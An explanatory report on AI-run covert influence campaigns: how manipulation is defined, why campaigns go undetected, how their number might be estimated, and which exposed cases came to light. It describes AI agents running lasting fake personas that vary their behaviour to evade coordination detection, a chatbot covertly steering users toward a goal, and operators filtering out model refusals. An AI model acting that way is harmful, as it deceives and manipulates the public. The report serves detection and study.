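# Undetected AI manipulation campaigns: how they could go unnoticed and how they might be found

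## What counts as an undetected manipulation campaign

An AI manipulation campaign is an organised, AI-assisted effort to change what people believe or do without their knowing who is influencing them, why, or how. Some campaigns work through fake accounts on social media and in forums. Others could work through a chatbot's answers, the ranking of a news feed or the choice of advertisements a person sees. Researchers have described a fair number of exposed cases, but it is much harder to establish how many more exist and whether they achieve anything, partly because "undetected" can mean several things.

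In a hypothetical case, a waste company wants to build an incinerator near a group of small towns and expects opposition. It hires a consultancy, which opens 500 accounts in the towns' online forums. Each account has a persona, an invented identity with a name, a picture and a history, such as a retired bus driver with a bad knee. The posts are written by a large language model, the type of AI system, trained to produce text, that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on. The consultancy runs the model as a collection of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, including reading threads and deciding when to reply. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately, so its developer cannot see how the consultancy uses it. For six months the personas talk mostly about bins, schools and football, but occasionally one mentions a cousin who lives beside an incinerator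 and never notices it. The council then approves the plant, with fewer objections than anyone expected.

The consultancy has run an influence operation, which is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does while concealing who is behind it. Social media companies use their own terms. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which governs Facebook and Instagram, prohibits "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning sophisticated deception by a network of accounts in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier wording also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but the current one does not. Meta applies the policy regardless of content or ideology. It would apply equally if 500 people had done the work without AI, and it doesn't depend on whether the cousin's story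 is true or whether any resident changed their mind.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Whether the consultancy manipulated anybody depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence. On their account, persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, through arguments or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the coerced person knows it. Manipulation steers people without their awareness, or in ways that defeat assumptions they can usually rely on. It can therefore involve true information and lead to a sensible choice. In one of their examples, friends of a martini lover secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober, which is what the drinker wanted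 on reflection, but has still been manipulated. By the same reasoning, the personas manipulate residents even if every figure they give about emissions is correct, because residents assume they are hearing from real neighbours.

An ordinary advertisement mostly passes this test because viewers know roughly what it is for, even if they don't understand the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic health warnings on cigarettes. People understand why the warnings are there, so the influence is open, but it would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print them. Their clearest case of manipulative advertising is a strategy for identifying moments when teenagers felt insecure or worthless, described in a leaked Facebook document that newspapers reported on in 2017. A teenager who saw the advertisement would not know why it had appeared at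 that moment. Facebook denied offering such targeting.

The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation is visible. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that anyone who sees the pressure and yields has either been coerced or been moved by a bad reason. That division seems to me too neat for guilt trips, and many philosophers reject it.

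A rival account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, which are far less powerful than popular accounts claim. If it means any influence that is not rational, it also covers anti-smoking photographs of diseased lungs and wearing a suit to an interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful version by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, in which manipulators exploit a person's reasoning and turn it against itself. This fits the incinerator example well, because a resident who counts twenty neighbours at ease with the plant and concludes that it is probably fine is reasoning sensibly from forged evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses a related definition for chatbots, in which rational persuasion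 offers facts and reasons that can survive scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the capacity to reason.

On this view, an advertisement that gives accurate information is usually persuasion, though the selection of facts can still mislead. The dispute is about advertising that works by image and association. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. Tom Beauchamp in 1984 and Roger Crisp in 1987 argued that advertising of this kind can manipulate people. In 1997 Michael Phillips gathered evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers.

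Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators either deceive their targets or play on a supposed weakness in them. The second condition covers guilt trips, and it would also cover a plainly labelled casino advertisement that a company aims at people it knows to be problem gamblers. The same advertisement on a bus shelter probably would not count. However, the definition does not explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

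For studying campaigns, a workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by hiding its source, aim or method from the person influenced, or by exploiting a weakness in their judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, similarly treats exploited vulnerabilities as central and concealment as frequent. Legal definitions differ from both.

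An algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention may settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that manipulation requires no intention, some say that a designer's carelessness is enough, and Susser and colleagues say that the influence must be deliberately hidden. A campaign has an organiser, so a feed that comes to steer its users without anyone intending it is a different problem, although a user could hardly tell the two apart.

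### What can go unnoticed

Three facts about the incinerator campaign could each go unnoticed: a machine wrote the posts, one consultancy ran the 500 accounts, and some residents changed their minds. A content trace is evidence in the message itself that a machine wrote it. A behavioural trace is evidence of a common operator in how the accounts act, such as shared timing, devices or links. An effect trace is a measurable change in belief or conduct that investigators can attribute to the campaign.

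Finding one of these does not mean finding the others. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, treat discovering an operation and detecting AI text as separate challenges, and note that investigators who catch a network of fake accounts may have few clues about whether a machine wrote the posts. Conversely, a detector that correctly flags a forum post as machine-written may have found a resident who asked a chatbot to tidy up the grammar. The general reason, according to *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-run campaigns on an artificial social platform, is that influence operations are processes and so are hard to study from their content alone.

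A campaign's effects are even harder to establish. The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation left plenty of behavioural evidence. However, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the operation's content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures might miss.

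Even manipulative wording is a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss public policy with a chatbot that had a covert goal. Manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, appeared in 30.3 percent of its replies when the researchers told it to use them and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal. Both versions influenced participants more than static information cards did, and the study found no significant difference in influence between them despite the gap in cues.

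An effect without the other traces is just as ambiguous. Suppose a poll finds that opposition to the incinerator has fallen by ten points. The campaign may have caused the drop, or rising electricity bills may have. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that analysts can assess digital influence rigorously only by comparing behaviour with what would probably have happened without the intervention. Here, analysts have no otherwise identical towns without the personas to use for comparison.

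Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. Deception works the same way. We can show that someone lied by examining only the liar, but to show that they deceived another person, we must also know what that person came to believe. Because evidence about the target is often unavailable, Susser and colleagues prefer to speak of manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A campaign can therefore use manipulative practices and go undetected without manipulating anyone.

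Whether a campaign counts as undetected also depends on who has failed to notice it. The forum's moderators may spot a campaign that fools residents. Companies and intelligence agencies have presumably found some campaigns that the public has never heard of. Meta says that its public reports do not cover all its enforcement against inauthentic behaviour, and Goldstein and Lohn expect intelligence agencies to keep some of their discoveries secret.

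### Public posts and private channels

The 500 personas post publicly, so a suspicious moderator, or a researcher with a copy of the forum, can compare the accounts and look for patterns. Now suppose the consultancy also pays for a planning-advice chatbot on a local website and instructs it to present the plant favourably. A resident asks about asthma and gets a reassuring selection of true facts. The neighbours don't see the exchange, and there is no network of accounts to detect. The only behavioural evidence is the instruction and some conversation logs on a company's computers.

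What stays hidden also depends on the channel. Chatbot users already know that a machine is answering, so signs of machine writing don't help reveal the hidden part, which is the aim behind the answers. An individually targeted advertisement may carry its sponsor's name while the reason a particular person received it stays hidden. In a personalised feed, every item can be genuine while the selection steers the user. Susser and colleagues compare digital platforms to eyeglasses, which people look through and forget. Users also can't normally compare their feed with someone else's.

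Fake accounts can also operate in private. Goldstein and Lohn observed in 2023 that propagandists had already moved some work from public platforms to private groups and encrypted channels, and listed one-on-one chats among the possible uses of language models. In these private settings, only the recipient and sometimes the service provider have a copy of the message.

### What language models and agents changed

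Networks of fake accounts are older than language models, but people had to run them, and busy staff reused the same text across many accounts. OpenAI warned in an early forecast that models could make operations harder to discover by producing fresh text each time, and that chatbots might generate propaganda live. Agents add memory and persistence. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt to people's responses in real time, working across several platforms with little human oversight. An agent posing as a retired bus driver can stay consistent in May with what it posted about his bad knee in January, and can answer a sceptic within a minute.

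A manipulation campaign doesn't need a large company's model. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can sustain political personas and argue back when challenged, although the personas' consistency may help investigators detect them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of operations. They write that researchers had instead expected more sophisticated and deceptive operations, and their subtitle calls the material "AI slop".

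### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely measure whether an operation changed minds, so investigators often measure how far its message spread. The standard tool is from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Investigators start from the "insertion point", the community where an operation first plants its message, and look for "breakout moments", when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience.

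| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or presence on several with no breakout | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon, whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
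| Three | Several breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news media reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from two Russian accounts in 2017 |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other major influencer amplifies it | WikiLeaks offering in 2016 to host Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen |
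| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's national chair after the emails came out |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move down the scale as well as up. Nimmo states that the scale approximates only potential impact. Outsiders seldom know what an operation was meant to achieve. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody can say whether that was a success without knowing the aim.

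The incinerator campaign would rank in Category One or Two on this scale, the same as unread spam, because its personas never leave the forums where they started. The council's vote would raise it to Category Six only if someone could show that the campaign caused the vote, and the scale exists because investigators usually cannot show such effects. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fails for those that do not need it. It quotes the AI developer Anthropic, which in April 2025 called for additional measures of "relationship building and community integration" after disrupting an operation of the second type. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI systems. Assessing the planning-advice chatbot would require such a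 framework, because the chatbot produces no posts for people to share.

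## What can be inferred from campaigns that were never found

In June 2023, Goldstein and Lohn listed five ways to find out whether propagandists were using tools like ChatGPT. People might recognise machine-written text, or software might flag it. Journalists might infiltrate or interview propaganda units, AI developers might check what their customers were doing, and intelligence agencies might hack the operators. Each method works better for some campaigns than others. For example, journalists have got inside troll farms by applying for advertised jobs, but a campaign that uses AI may need fewer employees. Goldstein and Lohn wrote that researchers lacked a strong understanding of how many influence operations were taking place, and warned against generalising from the few public cases.

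The argument that AI campaigns are probably running undetected is roughly as follows. Governments and companies were paying for covert influence long before language models existed, and the models are cheap. An operator can use an open-weight model without any developer monitoring how it is used. The campaigns that investigators do catch often have careless operators, which suggests that careful ones are escaping detection.

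Menczer's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* gives an example of such carelessness. In mid-2023, researchers at Indiana University found more than a thousand automated accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams, because the programmers had failed to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused a request. The researchers' own bot-detection tool could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. Menczer believes the network was "only the tip of the iceberg", since better programmers would have filtered out the refusals or used a model without safeguards. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how many such networks went undetected.

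### The swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues develop the argument most fully in their paper on malicious AI swarms, which *Science* published in January 2026 after a preprint. They describe a mechanism with four steps.

Three features define a swarm: lasting personas, coordination and adaptation. Lasting personas can join a community and build trust over months. Their coordination is hard to spot because investigators usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and each persona posts in its own way and at its own times. To adapt, the agents track which posts attract replies and likes, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. The paper suggests that a swarm with enough feedback might run millions of small tests.

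The last step is false consensus. People treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence for it, which is sensible when those others decided independently. The twenty contented neighbours in the incinerator example share one operator, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the operator's word. The operator can also place personas in groups that normally disagree, so that all sides seem to accept the view. Some real people then adopt it and repeat it. If every step works, the result looks like an ordinary change in public opinion, and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

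The paper describes the resulting harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". Its evidence of what had already happened is more limited: deepfakes in several 2024 elections, laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs, and a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seemed to be aimed at the software that gathers training data for AI. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, who also co-wrote the paper, adds a Russia-linked bot farm of 968 X accounts, leaked documents describing an AI persona system called GoLaxy, and Doublespeed, a start-up that advertises the ability to control thousands of social media accounts. But documents and advertisements show only that someone is building or selling a product. Goldstein and Lohn had already noted that firms selling covert influence have an incentive to exaggerate their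 use of AI.

Part of the forecast came true within months. A *New York Times* investigation, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that hundreds of agents running on Chinese open-weight models had opened networks of fake accounts and coordinated their posts with little human involvement. American officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude and traced them to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two Israeli companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, one of the companies, IntelEye, said it was doing defensive research and that its agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

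Investigators have seen AI agents run and coordinate personas, but the public evidence for adaptation is weaker. Meta said in August 2026 that bad actors had built AI into systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content", but the *Times* noted that Meta gave no details of the Iranian and Israeli campaigns it had identified.

False consensus among real people is still a forecast, supported mainly by simulations. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 200 people discussing abortion over 50 rounds, using language models with profiles based on real Reddit users. Most of the simulated people favoured one side, and the researchers added 80 agents who argued for the other. When they withdrew the agents after ten rounds, opinion largely returned to where it would have been without them. When they waited until round 30, support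 for the agents' side stayed 5.5 points higher after the agents were gone and a platform could no longer find them. With 20 agents or fewer, the researchers detected no shift. Because the simulated people were language models, the results are weak evidence of how easily real people would change their minds.

A later review, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), found "no clear evidence" in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were operating at scale. It divides AI campaigns into four levels: people using AI to write content, people directing a set of synthetic personas, agents that adapt with reduced supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. The campaigns in the *Times* investigation seem to fall around the second and third levels. Schroeder and colleagues treat the fourth level as speculative and expect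 operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones.

### How many campaigns could be missing

Suppose that investigators have found 20 AI campaigns, and that they had the same probability *p* of finding any campaign that existed. If there are *N* campaigns, they should find about *Np* of them. Twenty discoveries therefore suggest a total of 20/*p*, and the expected number missed is

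20/*p* − 20 = 20(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Probability of finding each campaign (*p*) | Expected number missed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 380 |

Chance also affects the number of campaigns missed, but much less than *p* does. At *p* = 0.2, chance could easily make the number 60 or 100 instead of 80, whereas lowering *p* to 0.05 raises it by 300. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it is probably changing. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) note in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, and Menczer says that researchers have lost access to the platform data they need. However, AI developers now look for influence operations among their own users, which gives investigators a new source of evidence.

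Counting campaigns is also a rough way to measure the problem, because the formula counts each one equally regardless of size. In August 2026, Meta removed an Iran-based network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Jackson and Hendrix mention a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down.

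A failed search is more reassuring when *p*, the probability that the search finds a campaign that exists, is higher. Suppose half of 100 towns have a covert campaign on their local forum, and an investigator checks them all without raising any false alarms. If *p* is 0.2, the investigator finds 10 campaigns and misses 40. That leaves 90 towns with a clean result, of which 40, or 44 percent, have a campaign. If *p* is 0.9, the investigator misses only five campaigns, so five of the 55 towns with a clean result, or 9 percent, have one.

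Repeating a weak search helps only if the searches are independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a campaign exists, and each search has a 20 percent chance of finding it if it does. Five independent searches that found nothing would lower the probability that it exists to 25 percent, but five searches that all miss the same campaigns would lower it only to 44 percent, the same as a single search.

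The conclusion also depends on how likely a campaign seemed before the search. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a campaign in their town, a weak search that finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. A failed search never makes a campaign more likely. It does mean that any campaign that exists is more likely to be well hidden, and these two claims are easy to confuse. Because finding nothing is slight evidence against a campaign, the case for undetected campaigns has to rest on motives, costs and the campaigns already known.

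### Why known campaigns are a poor sample

The calculation above assumed that all campaigns are equally easy to find, which is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 campaigns are crude and 80 are careful, and that investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each crude one and a 2.5 percent chance of finding each careful one. They would find about 18 crude campaigns and two careful ones. Anyone who generalized from those 20 would conclude that 90 percent of AI campaigns are crude, when the true share is 20 percent.

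The most reassuring evidence comes from campaigns that were found. Graphika's description of AI propaganda as slop may be accurate for the operations it examined but wrong about the rest. In 2024, Meta's head of threat investigations said generative AI "hasn't really impacted our ability to detect" covert networks, ThePrint reported. Meta based that judgement on networks it had caught, so it could not have counted any that AI had helped to escape.

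Academic research has the same problem because it relies heavily on data that platforms choose to release. *Paths to Influence* (2023) says that such datasets have "a medley of selection issues" and can miss activity on platforms that do not report. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) still uses data on 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and notes that the company no longer provides this data.

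Undetected campaigns also distort tests of new detection methods. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) scored its method on the assumption that Twitter had already found every campaign in the topics it studied. If the method had found a real campaign that Twitter had missed, the find would have counted as a mistake. The paper acknowledges that its results would then underestimate the method.

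Detection also depends on geography and language. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) held discussions with more than seventy people working on influence operations, who called for more capacity to investigate campaigns in the Global South. Some investigators struggled even to get platform staff to respond to reports of suspicious activity. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues write that automated detection works less well in languages with little training data. The same shortage makes AI personas in those languages less convincing, so it is not obvious whether it helps campaigns or investigators more.

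A campaign can escape notice because it is skilful or because hardly anyone saw it, so the 80 careful campaigns in the example could just as well be feeble ones. Hiding can also make a campaign weaker, because an operator who wants a large audience usually has to take more risks. Tech Policy Press' *Old meets new in online influence* describes an Indian network that showed its posts only to accepted friends, probably to avoid detection, so few other people could see them. An Iranian network linked to websites that people could open only with Tor, a browser for anonymous use.

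Private conversations may be an exception. A chatbot that steers its users one at a time doesn't need its messages to spread, so staying hidden limits its influence less.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large pieces of software.

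Here is an invented example for influence operations. A social media company finds 30 AI campaigns in a year, and a university team working separately finds 20. Ten campaigns are on both lists. The company found 10 of the team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all campaigns. If its 30 are half of the total, the total is 60. In general, if the two lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries and share *m* of them, the estimate is

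*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 30 × 20/10 = 60.

Between them, the lists contain 40 different campaigns, so the estimate is that neither investigator found the other 20.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every campaign is equally easy to find. Suppose the university found five of the ten shared campaigns only because the company tipped it off. Without the tips, the university would have had 15 campaigns, five of them shared, and the estimate would have been 30 × 15/5 = 90. The lists would still contain 40 different campaigns, but the estimated number missed would be 50 instead of 20.

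Investigators often share leads. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says Meta publishes threat indicators for other researchers. Past discoveries also lead to new ones. The Record reported that Meta found one Iranian network partly through the network's links to Iranian operations that investigators had already identified.

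Uneven detectability causes a larger error. If two independent investigators search for the 20 crude and 80 careful campaigns from before, with the same chances of success, each finds about 20. About 16 of these are on both lists, nearly all of them crude, because both investigators catch the same easy cases. The formula then gives a total of about 25, when the real number is 100.

The estimate can leave out campaigns that use privately run models. Anthropic's report covers misuse of Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two operations that OpenAI disrupted. If an operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, neither company has logs of its use. An estimate based on the two developers' lists would omit all such campaigns, however many there were. Adding a social media company's list would help, because platforms can still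 catch the accounts. The total would still be too low if platforms caught these campaigns less often than those that developers could warn them about.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Two investigators' lists will appear to have few campaigns in common if they watch different countries, or if they give the same operation different names without realising it. Statisticians can relax some of the assumptions if they have more lists. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, allow for lists that depend on one another and for some cases being harder to catch than others. Their method still needs an assumption about how some of the lists are related among the cases that the other lists missed.

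Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for influence operations. A useful one would need fairly complete lists of detected campaigns and agreement on what counts as one campaign, but Meta, for one, does not publish all its enforcement actions. The *Science* paper proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of independent organisations that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. Its records might make such an estimate possible if they showed who found each campaign first and who acted on a tip.

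### Whether anything could refute the claim

A sceptic could fairly object that no evidence could refute the claim that at least one undetected campaign exists somewhere. Its supporters can treat a discovered campaign as evidence that the danger is real, and a failed search as evidence that campaigns are well hidden. The claim is also not very interesting, since almost everyone would accept it. A claim that there are many such campaigns, or that they are much better than the known ones, has consequences that people can check later.

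Leaks are probably the best test, because they don't depend on a platform's detection systems. Suppose leaked files from propaganda firms describe ten campaigns. *p* is probably quite high if platforms had already removed eight of them, and low if they had removed only two. The leaked campaigns would not be a random sample either, but their biases would differ from those of the campaigns that platforms catch.

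A low detection rate also implies that investigators will keep finding old campaigns. The Iranian network in The Record's report began on X in 2024, reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, and operated there for months before Meta disrupted it late that year. About 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but real users barely engaged with them. The case supports the worry that campaigns go unnoticed for a long time, but also the reply that they often achieve little in the meantime. The typical delay before detection may be longer than in the known cases, because nobody can measure it for a campaign that is still hidden.

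Evidence from propagandists themselves could more directly undermine the claim that dozens of sophisticated swarms are already at work. Goldstein and Lohn point out that interviews with propagandists, or records from their computers, could show that they were not using language models at all. That would be better evidence than an investigator's failure to spot machine-written text. Today the same sources could show that an operator had tried autonomous agents and gone back to paid staff. The claim will also become much harder to defend if leaks and late discoveries over the next few years reveal only small, crude campaigns.

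### Perception hacking

Exaggerating the number of hidden campaigns can also do harm. Meta uses the term "perception hacking" for attempts to exploit people's fear of influence operations by creating a false impression that manipulation is everywhere. An operator with a few hundred ignored accounts could claim to have swung an election, and news coverage of the claim might have more effect than the accounts themselves. *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reported the company's concern before that year's American midterm elections, when Meta had not yet seen any coordinated inauthentic network specifically targeting the midterms. David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, wanted people to understand that such operations are "sometimes not that effective".

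Schroeder and colleagues also suggest in the *Science* paper that some operators may welcome exposure, because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. People may also accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. In the incinerator example, the consultancy could spread a rumour that a rival firm had filled the forums with fake objectors. Residents might then ignore the real ones, and the consultancy might not need any personas. Claims of Chinese meddling in American disputes over data centres could have a similar effect. Even if some are correct, they give people a convenient reason to dismiss neighbours who simply don't want a data centre nearby.

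The evidence for this harm is weaker than the reasoning. Meta's warning and the *Science* paper both describe how exaggerated fears could damage trust, but neither measures how much damage they have done. Researchers could measure this by telling a random group of people that hidden campaigns are widespread, then comparing their trust in election results or online discussions with that of people who had not been told. Some loss of trust would be justified, since someone who learns that a tenth of the accounts on their local forum are fake ought to trust it less. The harm comes from distrust that goes beyond the facts, which is hard to measure when nobody knows how many campaigns have been missed.

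## How known AI-run campaigns came to light

Exposed campaigns are the best record of what covert influence with AI looks like in practice, though we can't infer from them how many others exist. The most important details of each are how long it ran, what exposed it and how many people it reached. Most reports come from AI developers, which can see what customers ask their models to do, and social media companies, which can see how accounts behave. The rest come from journalists, academics and leakers.

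### The advertising agency with 70 news sites

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran one of them. Within ten weeks in mid-2025, the operators registered web domains that they turned into about 70 news sites that looked local and independent. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, adding a political slant. The reporters named in the bylines did not exist. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

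The agency sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. It had no politics of its own, and Anthropic concluded that it was selling influence to clients. At least one client may have had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Articles about that conflict helped to expose the network, because its supposedly unconnected sites published almost identical ones within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. The sites also shared hosting, which allowed investigators to connect them to a single operator's Claude account.

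The operation published near-copies of the same text across its sites, even though Claude could have written new text for each one. It published them on a schedule that no group of independent newsrooms would keep.

Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience. However, its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had probably run for at least four months before Anthropic stopped it. The public heard about it in September 2026, more than a year after it began.

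### Ten exposed campaigns

Campaigns labelled "AI-run" vary widely in how much AI they use. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, found that every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour it described had used generative AI. Some used it for little more than creating fake profile photos, while others had automated the production of text, images and video. Meta wrote that a year earlier AI-generated content had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

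Two of the cases below come from OpenAI's October 2026 report on "false front" operations, which is summarised in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Others came from outside the companies. Defense One (2025) covered leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in the *New York Times*, first reported the agent-run accounts. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed the network it named PRISONBREAK in October 2025.

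| Campaign | How long it ran | What gave it away | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic | Not public; the station dates from 2017 | A tip from outside researchers | Daily FM broadcasts and local news sites; Category Four |
| French agency's news sites | At least four months from mid-2025 | Near-identical stories within three minutes; shared hosting | Little engagement; Category Two |
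| Malaysian election platform | Its news site dates from May 2026 | Anthropic's internal detection | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign of a real audience; Category Two |
| Bangladeshi fake-news pipeline | Not public; about 100 batches of stories | Anthropic's internal investigation | Videos on three platforms, no evidence of a wider audience; Category Three |
| Israel-based commenting network | Probably several months | Meta's investigation of suspected networks | About 248,000 Instagram followers, some possibly fake |
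| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Active by May 2026, exposed in October | Activity in ChatGPT accounts, mainly internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials; Category Five |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | About 15 months from July 2025 | Activity in ChatGPT accounts | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| PRISONBREAK (probably Israel) | About nine months of regular posting | A fake video of an air strike that appeared too early | Limited engagement; tens of thousands of views for some posts |
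| GoLaxy (China) | Unknown; the firm dates from 2010 | Leaked company documents | Unknown |
| Iranian agent-run accounts | First half of 2026 | Investigations by US intelligence and technology companies | Nearly 80,000 followers |

### Company logs

Anthropic found seven of its nine cases through its own monitoring and investigations. Developers have an unusual advantage in detecting campaigns because operators often use a model for planning before they publish anything. Anthropic can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still choosing targets. It can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public posts and other companies' data for that.

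The most useful logs often have little to do with propaganda. In the Dark Clark case, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. These reports described their front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see them using its models to make campaign material.

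The centre had employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. Antoniuk reports that they did their research in good faith and that much of what the centre published was their original work. Software that detects machine-written text would rightly have cleared that work, and an undercover journalist working there might not have noticed anything odd. The Russian role came to light through the operators' paperwork, and the staff could not have revealed it.

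Chinese operators have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes "cyber special operations" that the company discovered because someone was using ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts polishing work reports that discussed how to keep their activity secure. The Diplomat (2025) had already noted China-linked operators using AI to draft internal reports in the summer of 2025. Influence operations are bureaucracies, and their staff have the same reasons as anyone else to use a chatbot for boring writing.

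A small amount of AI-written material can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

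None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models, so if the operators had written their own promotional posts, OpenAI would have had much less reason to look at the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted another of the listed authors, who had not known the site was using her name. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine their relationship to the Russian operators.

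### Shared infrastructure and operators' mistakes

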